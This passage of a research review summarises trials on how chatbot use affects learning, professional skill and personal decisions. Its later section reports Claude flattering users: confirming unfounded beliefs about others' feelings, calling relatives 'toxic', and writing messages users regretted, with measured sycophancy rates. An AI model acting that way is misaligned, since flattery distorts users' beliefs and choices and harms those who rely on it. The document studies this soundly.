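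The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People read two short texts with conflicting views and chose how one author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: chatbot group | Solved alone: controls | Skipped: chatbot group | Skipped: controls |
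|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so some of the gap may be due to people giving up. But even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, this would explain only about half of the gap in each trial, and the rest comes from wrong answers.

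Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers within seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. If they are right, some of the harm may be a temporary reluctance to make an effort, especially when nothing depends on the result. That reluctance might be gone by the next morning, but the researchers tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether it lasts.

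### Who took answers and who asked for hints

In the second fractions trial, 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Another 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification, and they solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. This pattern could mean that answers harm learning and hints don't, but it isn't enough to show that.

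But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. The remaining 12% said they had not used it at all, so they had practised much as the controls had, yet they solved 89% of the final problems. They were probably better at fractions to begin with, or more determined. Similarly, people who found fractions hard or boring may have been more likely to ask for answers, and they might have scored below the control average even without the chatbot.

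These groups had not differed significantly on the easy problems at the start, but three one-step problems are a poor guide to who will manage harder ones or keep trying. The people who took answers also scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the first three, while the controls scored one point higher. The chatbot could have caused that drop, or weaker solvers could have struggled as the problems got harder.

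### Assigning the hints at random

To test whether the kind of help matters, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned different kinds of help to nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. During practice, one group had textbooks and notes, another had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, and a third had a version of the same chatbot instructed to give hints instead of answers.

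Bastani and colleagues found that students with the plain chatbot got 48% higher practice grades than the control group but 17% lower exam grades. Students with the hint-giving tutor got 127% higher practice grades than the control group and did about as well in the exam. These percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 50 marks out of 100 in the exam, the students with the plain chatbot would have averaged 41.5.

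This is much better evidence than the split in the fractions trial, because the students didn't choose their version. But the researchers had also given the tutor the correct solutions, so the versions differed in more than the hints. The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time, according to Dolan, and most students who used it asked for the answer, so some of the loss may have come from copying its mistakes. A 2026 model would make far fewer mistakes, but that would probably not remove the whole effect, since the chatbot in the fractions trials had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

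The tutor group's results also show that practice grades are a poor measure of learning when a chatbot is helping. These students' practice grades were more than double the control group's, but they learned no more. They also overestimated their exam results, and students with the plain chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

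### Learning a new programming tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. The 52 participants knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

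The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing requests.

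The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. People without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think these people learned by doing so. If so, people who used the assistant missed the practice that would have helped them most in checking an AI's code later.

Screen recordings show that people in the AI group used the assistant in different ways, and their scores differed widely. Twelve people mostly left the coding or debugging to the assistant. They fell into three patterns of use, with average scores between 24% and 39%. Another 12 asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code, and their patterns averaged between 65% and 86%. The two people with the 86% average had let the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant,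 so their choices may not have caused the differences in scores, and some patterns had only two or three people. As a group, those who asked for explanations did about as well as the people without AI, so there is no sign that the assistant taught them anything extra.

### Thinking before asking

How often people ask for help may be a poor predictor of how much they will learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the study, two of the three groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object but slightly lowered their score. A simple program supplied this help, so the study is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

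All three groups improved between the first and last parts of the study, when no help was allowed. The group that had never had the button improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order fits the idea that easy help reduces learning, but the statistical evidence for a difference between cheap help and none is weak. By the end, all groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had none.

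Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before they asked for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more, but the number of requests was not related to improvement after the researchers adjusted for initial ability. Someone who thinks for three minutes and then asks for two hints may therefore learn more than someone who immediately asks for one. As with the fractions, this is a correlation, and people who like puzzles may both think for longer and improve faster.

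### A trial in which students learned more

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, while the others had only ordinary sources such as Wikipedia and the library's website.

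Students who had been allowed to use AI averaged about 63.5% on a test taken without it straight afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others, a difference of 0.28 SD. The test had only five questions, so this is about a third of a question per student. On a second test a week later, the AI group scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher. Students also wrote another essay without AI that week, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 SD higher. About 30% of the students who were allowed to use AI didn't, so the average gain among those who did may have been larger.

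The task may explain why this result differs from the others. People learn to add fractions by practising, but a good explanation can teach them how carbon capture works. These students also knew that they were mainly there to learn and that their pay depended on how well they did, while the programmers learning Trio were told to work quickly.

The students also used AI differently. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. In the second fractions trial, about 70% of those who used the chatbot mainly used it to get answers. The few students who had AI do the work submitted better first essays than the control group, but the advantage disappeared within a week. These students chose to work this way, so the comparison can't show that it held them back.

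### Competitive programmers

These trials are too short to show the effects of years of practice with AI. Yao looked for signs of such effects in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for patterns that AI use would probably produce. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per solved problem, and make fewer quick retries after an error.

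Most of the users had never reached the finals of the two major contests in the study, which are held in person and don't allow AI. Among these users, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted by one standard deviation improved their Codeforces rating by about 18 points less after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the group's average gain. There was no clear link among users who had reached the finals. Among finalists in the university contest who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the AI style tended to score higher in the contest, although this result was borderline.

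This evidence is indirect because Yao never observed whether anyone used AI. A programmer who thinks carefully before submitting would look much the same in the data as one who copies from a chatbot. The timing of the shift in how people practised also does not closely match the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. In addition, the ratings come from unsupervised online contests, where some users may also have had AI help.

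The finalists are also a selected group. A student who used a chatbot for every practice problem and learned little would probably have failed the qualifying rounds, most of which also keep AI out. The lack of a link among finalists therefore doesn't show that AI-style practice was harmless for people who hoped to qualify. The prospect of an AI-free contest may have made some students practise more seriously, or the contest may have selected those who would have done so anyway, and the data fit both explanations.

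### Replacing practice or supporting it

Yao distinguishes between AI that replaces the learner's practice and AI that supports it, and expresses the idea in a simple model:

skill gained = L(e, a)

Here e is the learner's own effort, a is how much she uses AI, and L is the function that turns the two into skill. Yao assumes that L(0, a) = 0, so someone who makes no effort learns nothing however much AI she uses. He also assumes that AI makes effort more productive, for example by clearing up a misunderstanding that would have held the learner up for half an hour.

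Suppose a trainee at Ruth's company has an hour to practise writing letters, and a chatbot's explanations make each minute of her own effort teach her 25% more. If she works as hard as she would without it, she learns as much as she would in 75 minutes alone, but if she lets it do half the work, she learns only as much as in 37.5 minutes. She breaks even at 48 minutes of her own effort (48 × 1.25 = 60), so the chatbot helps her learn only if she does more than 80% of the work herself.

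When a trial lets people use a chatbot as they like, its result is an average of these gains and losses. This could explain why the result was negative in the fractions trial, where most users took answers, and positive in the undergraduate trial, where most asked for explanations. It also fits the school trial, in which the tutor that gave hints left more of the work to the students. Chess computers are an older example. They replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves, and Yao cites research in which training with them raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

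No one has tested this explanation directly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, found three experiments that randomly assigned the kind of help people received, but none that assigned how much of the thinking they did themselves. More effort is also not always better. In one of the three, a semester-long trial with 329 students, the odds that students revised their work were nearly three times as high when AI feedback told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. A question about a paragraph may not help a beginner who can't see what is wrong with it.

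### What short studies can't show

The fractions and reading trials took each person about 15 minutes. Daily chatbot use could have a larger effect if each session makes working alone feel harder, or a smaller one if students who fail an exam realise why and start asking for explanations. The Turkish students had four sessions with a technology that was still new to them, which is probably too few for such habits to form.

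A few studies waited longer before testing people. Fan describes a trial with 120 students in which those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. Together with the gain that Contractor and Reyes found after a week, this suggests that both good and bad effects can outlast the session. But people relearn things when they need them, and none of these trials followed anyone into a later course or a job.

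The trials also did not measure what people do with the time a chatbot saves them. A student who finishes her mathematics homework in ten minutes may spend the next hour on chemistry or a video game. The trials provide little evidence on whether trained professionals lose skills, because none of them tested people on tasks from their own jobs after months of using AI.

Fan cites a longer field study, which covered 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI can easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones, as would happen if many were copying answers. However, other things may have changed over the same period.

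Companies that run chatbots have a lot of data on how students use them, but not on what the students learn. Anthropic classified nearly half of 574,740 student conversations as direct requests, in which the student asked for something and got it with little discussion.

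## Do professionals lose skill or judgement after months of use?

Professionals may lose a skill once a tool takes over the work that kept it sharp, which researchers call deskilling. This is different from the risk that beginners who let a chatbot do the work never learn the skill. The evidence for deskilling is thin and mixed. In the most careful trial so far, patent lawyers who had worked with an AI tool for three months did somewhat better on a task without it than lawyers who had not used it, but only the experienced ones improved on average. A study of doctors, who used a very different kind of AI, suggests a loss of skill.

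### Three months of patent drafting

A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, which are sentences defining what the patent protects. One word in a claim can be costly, because if the claim specifies a steel hinge, a competitor may be free to sell the same product with an aluminium one. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that hold up in court.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), by the economist David Autor of MIT and six Google employees, reports a trial with patent lawyers. Park (2026) describes the trial in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper. Google invited 24 law firms that regularly handle its patents, and 11 took part. Of 133 lawyers at these firms, the researchers randomly chose 90 to receive InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool. The other 43 used only their usual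 legal software until the trial ended. InFlow could rewrite a passage on request, insert new text, look for inconsistencies and give feedback in a chat window. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and Google updated the tool several times during that period.

About 10 days after joining, and again at about 90 days, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application from an inventor's notes and drawings. Only the group with InFlow could use AI. Lawyers at a separate firm, who didn't know who had used AI, scored the drafts on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and whether the patent could be enforced.

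The drafts written with AI scored 0.34 SD higher at ten days and 0.38 SD higher at 90 days. The advantage hardly grew, so there is little sign that lawyers got better at using the tool with practice. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than senior ones, as in many of the single-task trials.

### Reviewing a draft without AI

The last task tested how well the lawyers worked without AI. Each had to correct, or "redline", a patent draft full of errors and list its strengths and weaknesses. Lawyers do this for each other at work, partly to catch words such as "essential" that needlessly narrow a patent's protection.

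| Lawyers | Had used InFlow | Had not | Difference in unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 45 | 22 | +0.45 SD |
| Junior | 17 | 7 | no average gain |
| All | 62 | 29 | +0.32 SD |

The overall figure of 0.32 SD comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter about education and work, and it is consistent with the separate figures for seniors and juniors. Of the 91 lawyers who finished this task, 67 were seniors. If the seniors gained 0.45 SD and the juniors gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.33 SD.

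On average, three months with the tool did not make the lawyers worse at reviewing. But juniors who had used AI had both more strong scores and more low ones than those who had not, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary of the trial by Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko.

The groups are small, however, so a simple comparison of averages has a margin of error of about 0.5 SD either way for the seniors and 0.9 SD for the juniors. The true effect on juniors could therefore be as large as the effect on seniors, or it could be a serious loss. Even the seniors' gain could be due to chance. Adjusting for differences between firms might shrink these margins, but probably not enough to show that the tool helped seniors more than juniors.

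The evidence that juniors' results became more spread out is weaker still. Suppose the tool made half of the juniors better by 0.5 SD and the other half worse by the same amount. The average would not change, and the standard deviation of their scores would rise by only about 12%, which is too little to detect with 24 people, seven of them controls. If the difference in spread was large enough to see, either the tool had very large effects in both directions or chance played a part.

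### What the review did not test

The trial did not end with a test of drafting a patent without InFlow. Deskilling would most likely appear in writing, since InFlow had taken over some of it. The lawyers with the tool may have done more reviewing than before, because they had to read whatever it wrote.

The faulty draft in the test was also written by AI, so someone who has spent three months reading such text may have learned where it tends to go wrong. That would be a real and increasingly useful skill, but it isn't the same as being a better patent lawyer. Similarly, after a year of correcting a chatbot's letters, Ruth might be very good at spotting a missing paragraph about appeals but still take an hour to write a letter from scratch.

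Time may also have mattered. The lawyers had four hours in total for the second draft and the review, so if AI made the drafting quicker, those who had it could spend longer on the review.

The trial's preregistered plan (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*) would have resolved some of these doubts. The lawyers were going to review drafts in both rounds, which would have shown how much each of them changed, but they did so only in the second. The plan also allowed for up to 350 participants, but 133 joined, and 91 of them finished the last task. The share who finished was about the same in both groups (69% with the tool and 67% without), so uneven dropout is not an obvious problem.

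### Why experience might help

Autor thinks lawyers need a foundation of knowledge before they can learn from the tool. He told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

For example, the tool might suggest a claim that covers a pump "comprising a rubber seal". A senior lawyer may remember a case in which a similar phrase let a competitor avoid infringement by using silicone. She changes "rubber" to "flexible", and so practises the judgement that the review tested. A junior lawyer reads the same sentence, sees nothing wrong and moves on. His draft is better than one he could have written himself, but using the tool hasn't taught him what to look for, and he won't learn about the problem until a supervisor reads the draft or a competitor copies the pump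 with a silicone seal.

Junior lawyers may also have used the tool in different ways, which could explain the wider spread. In the trials with learners, people who asked for explanations later did better working alone than people who asked only for answers. A junior who asks why the tool suggested "flexible" might learn faster than he would working alone, while a colleague who accepts the change without asking learns nothing from it.

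Both explanations are guesses about what the lawyers were thinking, and there are more ordinary ones. The researchers describe the review as close to the judgement that senior lawyers use in their everyday work, so seniors may have had more chances to practise it during the three months, with or without the tool. Lawyers who have stayed for seven years are also a selected group. Some of the juniors will leave patent law because it doesn't suit them, and those who stay might get as much from the tool as today's seniors did.

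If Autor is right, the people who learn least from these tools may be among their heaviest users. The Signal cites OpenAI data showing that, six months after adopting OpenAI's tools, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. The comparison is imperfect because executives do different work, and employees may be asking for explanations rather than finished drafts. But Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence", and when a junior employee's drafts have improved, he and his supervisor may see no reason to worry.

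### Google's part in the trial

Google made the tool and funded and ran the study. Autor is a visiting fellow at Google, and his six co-authors work there. Lichtenberg reports that MIT's ethics committee decided the university was not engaged in the research, although Google described the study as independent work that Autor did as part of his fellowship. Google's lawyers helped write the grading criteria. The participating lawyers knew which group they were in, and their firms earn money from Google, so some of those with the tool may have tried harder.

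The company's interests affected the design in one documented way. According to the registration, the researchers made the AI group twice as large as the control group partly to meet Google's goals for acquiring users. Splitting the same 91 lawyers equally would have made the margin of error only about 7% smaller.

The researchers guarded against bias by registering their plan before the results came in and using graders at an independent firm, who were not told who had used AI. The result for junior lawyers is also one that a company would not want to advertise. The finding that the tool caused no loss of skill on average is more reassuring, but it deserves more caution because it suits Google and rests on a single test of reviewing. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the trial tested one custom tool, and that three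 months is too short to establish effects on a career.

### Law students who used AI early

In a University of Minnesota trial published in April 2026, law students who had used AI on earlier tasks also did better on a later task without it. About 100 students completed a series of legal tasks. One group had AI from the start and the other only at the end, according to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog whose author commented on a draft of the paper.

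This resembles the result for undergraduates who used AI to read up on carbon capture or gene editing. A law student who gets a clear explanation of how several court decisions fit together can still use that understanding without the chatbot. The trial provides little evidence about deskilling, because it was short and the students had no long-established skill to lose. The researchers caution that longer use could still do harm.

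The second finding was that legal memos that had started out strong got worse when students revised them with AI at the end. Similarly, the experts wrote weaker advertisements when a language model drafted the text. A strong memo may owe its quality to an unusual argument or a careful qualification, which a chatbot may remove when asked to improve the memo. If the student then trusts the chatbot's version over her own, she replaces a good judgement with a more conventional one.

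But some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because a very high first score is partly luck. In the patent trial, two experts' scores for the same work correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Both groups of students could use AI for the revision, so comparing them doesn't show how the strong memos would have fared without it.

Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, is optimistic that lawyers can avoid such mistakes. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, he argues that lawyers need the same skills with a chatbot that they use against opponents, and that they should press it for counterarguments as they would press a witness. If he is right, this might be another reason senior patent lawyers did well, since they have had more years of practice at doubting what they read.

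### Doctors who stopped finding growths

The clearest sign of deskilling among professionals comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. After centres in Poland introduced AI detection software, doctors there found an adenoma in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the drop, that experience did not protect them, which is the opposite of what the patent trial suggests.

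The study was observational, though, and had no comparison centres without the software, so another change at the four centres may have caused the drop. This objection does not apply to the lawyers' trial, because it was randomised.

The software was also an image detector, not a chatbot. It draws a box around anything that looks suspicious, and the doctor only has to look at the box. Searching the rest of the image is tiring, and a doctor who has found the boxes reliable may gradually search less, even when the software is off. A chatbot's user is less passive because she has to write a request and normally reads the reply, though someone who pastes in the reply unread is almost as passive as that doctor.

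The two findings may not conflict. The detector took over searching, and the doctors searched worse once they no longer had it. InFlow took over part of the writing but left the reviewing to the lawyers, and the researchers tested their reviewing. People may lose skill at the tasks they hand over but keep, or even improve, their skill at the tasks they still do. The support agents who were still fast when their tool went down also fit this explanation, if they had kept reading its suggestions and learned from them. To test it, researchers would have to measure both kinds of skill in the same people, for example by asking the patent lawyers to draft as well as review without AI.

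### What workers say about their own thinking

Surveys cover many more occupations than these studies, but they can't measure skill. The best known is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They asked 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, to describe times they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

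This survey can't show that AI weakens the mind, though newspapers often cite it as evidence of that. Participants judged their own thinking, and nobody tested it. Thinking less about a task is also different from being less able to think about it. An accountant who barely reads an office party invitation written by a chatbot loses nothing. If she reads its summary of a new tax rule just as casually, she might make a mistake today and know less about tax next year. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. It's also unclear whether trusting the AI makes people think less, or whether people who don't want to think about a task persuade themselves that the AI can handle it.

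Programmers report similar worries. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, some feared that their deeper technical skills would fade, leaving them unable to check the AI's code. A few said they sometimes did tasks by hand to stay in practice. Their fear is reasonable because they know their own work, but they were guessing about skills that nobody had measured. The developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI was making them faster that same day. A slow decline over a year must be harder to notice, especially for someone who seldom works without the tool.

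Self-reports can miss gains for the same reason. A senior patent lawyer cannot know that she reviews drafts better than she would have without InFlow.

### Can managers learn judgement second-hand?

Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for concern about managers. They argue that a manager's practical judgement, the ability to decide what to do when no rule quite fits, depends on first-hand experience. A manager who makes decisions herself sees the consequences. If a client leaves because a letter was correct but cold, she may remember that and handle the next case differently. A chatbot can tell her that cold letters drive clients away, but she won't have learned it from first-hand experience.

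The argument applies most strongly to people who are still gaining experience, and the junior patent lawyers roughly fit it. It is less convincing against chatbots in general. Managers have always learned a good deal second-hand, from books, training courses and older colleagues. A chatbot that drafts the routine letters could also give Ruth's manager more time to talk to clients. The effect on her judgement depends on whether she still makes the hard decisions and hears how they turned out, and a company could arrange its work either way.

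In some companies, chatbots may already be replacing older colleagues as a source of knowledge. The Signal describes a BambooHR survey of more than 1,600 American salaried workers, over a third of whom said that knowledge is now passed on mainly through AI. A trainee who takes every question to a chatbot may get answers faster than from her supervisor, but her supervisor won't find out what the trainee doesn't understand.

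No study has followed managers for long enough to test Lindebaum's argument, and the patent trial can't settle it for lawyers either. A lawyer with seven years' experience in 2025 had started work by 2018, well before ChatGPT, so the senior lawyers who did better with the tool had all learned to draft without one. The first lawyers to have used AI since their first week will reach seven years' experience around 2030. Until then, no one can tell whether they can learn from the tool as today's seniors did.

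## How often do people hand personal decisions to a chatbot?

People often ask chatbots for personal advice, but they seem to hand over their judgement completely in only a tiny share of conversations. Experts can't grade a decision to leave a job or a husband the way they graded the patent drafts, so researchers study the conversations, usually without knowing what people did afterwards.

Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% asked for advice about the user's own life, such as whether to take a job offer or move to a new city, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* The most common subjects were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). These figures count requests for advice, so they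 may include people who also asked a friend or a doctor and then made the decision themselves.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a research group called ACS tried to find conversations in which people might have lost some control over their own decisions. They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions go against her values.

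Anthropic illustrates these with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Suppose it is Ruth. The chatbot might falsely convince her that no other company would hire her. It might lead her to put salary first, although she has always cared more about time with her family. Or it might write a bitter resignation letter that she sends unchanged, although she believes in leaving on good terms. In the last case she knows the facts and what she values, but the letter doesn't reflect her values.

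By this definition, people can lose a skill or defer to someone else without being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want with GPS.

A conversation seldom reveals a user's values or what she did afterward. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness. A doctor could use this control to mislead her, but a good doctor uses it in her interest. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

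### A week of conversations

The study covered 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as requests for code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three measures.

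For beliefs, a mild case would be failing to correct a wrong statistic, and a severe one would be confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. For actions, a mild case would be a user asking whether to send a message now, and a severe one would be a user handing over many decisions in different parts of her life. If the potential for harm was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of actual harm. Software grouped and summarised similar conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

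| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs of actually distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, or roughly 720 conversations in the sample, and signs of actually distorted actions appeared in 0.018%, or roughly 270.

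These rates are low, but they add up to many conversations on a widely used chatbot. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs, 48,000 would show signs of distorted beliefs, and 18,000 would show signs of distorted actions. These figures count conversations, not people, since one user may have several such conversations in a day.

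Claude's rates also may not apply to other chatbots. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where there was hardly any potential for disempowerment. A chatbot that people use more for personal matters could have a higher overall rate even if it gave the same replies.

The rate varies widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential on at least one measure in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (In a chart on Anthropic's website, the figure for relationships is closer to 9.5%.) Across all subjects, the rate was at most 1.9%, which is the sum of the rates for the three measures and may count some conversations more than once. The 8% is not directly comparable with the 0.076%, which covers only severe cases on one measure.

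### What people asked for

These users asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they usually accepted its answer. Claude seldom pushed them into anything.

When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common problem was that Claude agreed with something the user already thought; it rarely made something up outright. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. For example, users would describe a glance, an emoji or a slow reply to a text, and Claude would declare that the other person loved them. Most of these conversations escalated as users built further theories on each confirmation.

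In the conversations about values, Claude called partners, relatives and colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what they deserved, without asking what they wanted from the relationship. In the conversations about actions, it often wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

Some users came back to say they regretted sending such a message. One group of about 50 conversations included remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, most of the users with signs of distorted beliefs kept those beliefs, even after ending relationships or losing money because of them.

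However, the rating model, like Claude, had only the user's account and could not check whether a husband really was manipulative. Its instructions were to classify great confidence about another person's hidden feelings as a distortion, so it may have counted some cases in which Claude was overconfident but right.

### How reliable are the rates?

To check the ratings, a person independently labelled 50 conversations on the three measures and four related risk factors, such as whether the user was in distress. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is good agreement for such a subjective task, but it is weak evidence that the rate of severe cases is accurate, because mistakes distort a count more when the thing being counted is rare.

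If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%, two thirds of the reported 0.076% for beliefs. A sample of 50 conversations is too small to detect that error rate, especially since the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. Ruling it out would take about 6,000 harmless conversations rated without a mistake.

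Other errors lead to undercounting. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss someone who asked about her marriage every evening for a month in separate chats. And a person who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely minimum. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of clear examples to check the ratings of actual harm against.

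Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own models as judges, and it has an interest in low numbers. It did publish some unflattering findings, as well as its rating instructions so that others can repeat the study on different chatbots. In a later pilot, it let researchers at Stanford and Oxford each analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 with a privacy-preserving tool, though its legal and privacy teams reviewed their plans first.

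### Users liked these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The share of positive ratings was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. This is partly a result of the method, because the model counted regret as one of those signs, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Conversations with signs of distorted beliefs still had above-average ratings, which would make sense if these users didn't realise they had been misled.

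Ratings like these could make the problem worse if developers train models on them. To check this, the researchers tested one of the preference models used to score answers during Claude's development. They used 360 artificial requests designed to draw out replies in which Claude takes over the user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not make such replies much more or less common, so this preference model neither reproduced nor corrected for users' apparent preference for them.

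In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Two new Claude models came out at about the same time, but the rise was gradual, and it may only reflect a change in who gives feedback. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may rate failed code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

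Later versions of Claude may agree with users less readily. In a spring 2026 study quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained its next models on examples of such guidance, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

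### Asking for an answer or for options

Severe cases are rare, but many people may hand over smaller judgements every day. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked at how people word their personal questions to chatbots. They distinguish asking the chatbot to settle a matter, which they call using it as an oracle, from asking for help in settling it oneself. The examples below show the four types of each request for Ruth, whose sister has not answered an invitation.

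| What Ruth wants | Using the chatbot as an oracle | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Is she angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain her silence?" |
| To judge what is right | Evaluator: "Was it wrong of me to invite her ex-husband?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see this?" |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I phone her?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
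| To express herself | Ghost-writer: "Write her a message." | Editor: "Make my draft friendlier." |

The researchers left out factual questions, programming, fiction and business letters. They also left out messages that only describe the user's feelings, because it isn't clear what the user wants from the chatbot.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, sorted the messages. Two human experts each agreed with its labels on about three quarters of a test sample. It was worst at recognising requests for interpretation. Of 30 messages that it put in this category, one expert agreed on nine and the other on 14. It was more reliable at identifying oracle requests of any kind, and each expert agreed with 78% of those labels.

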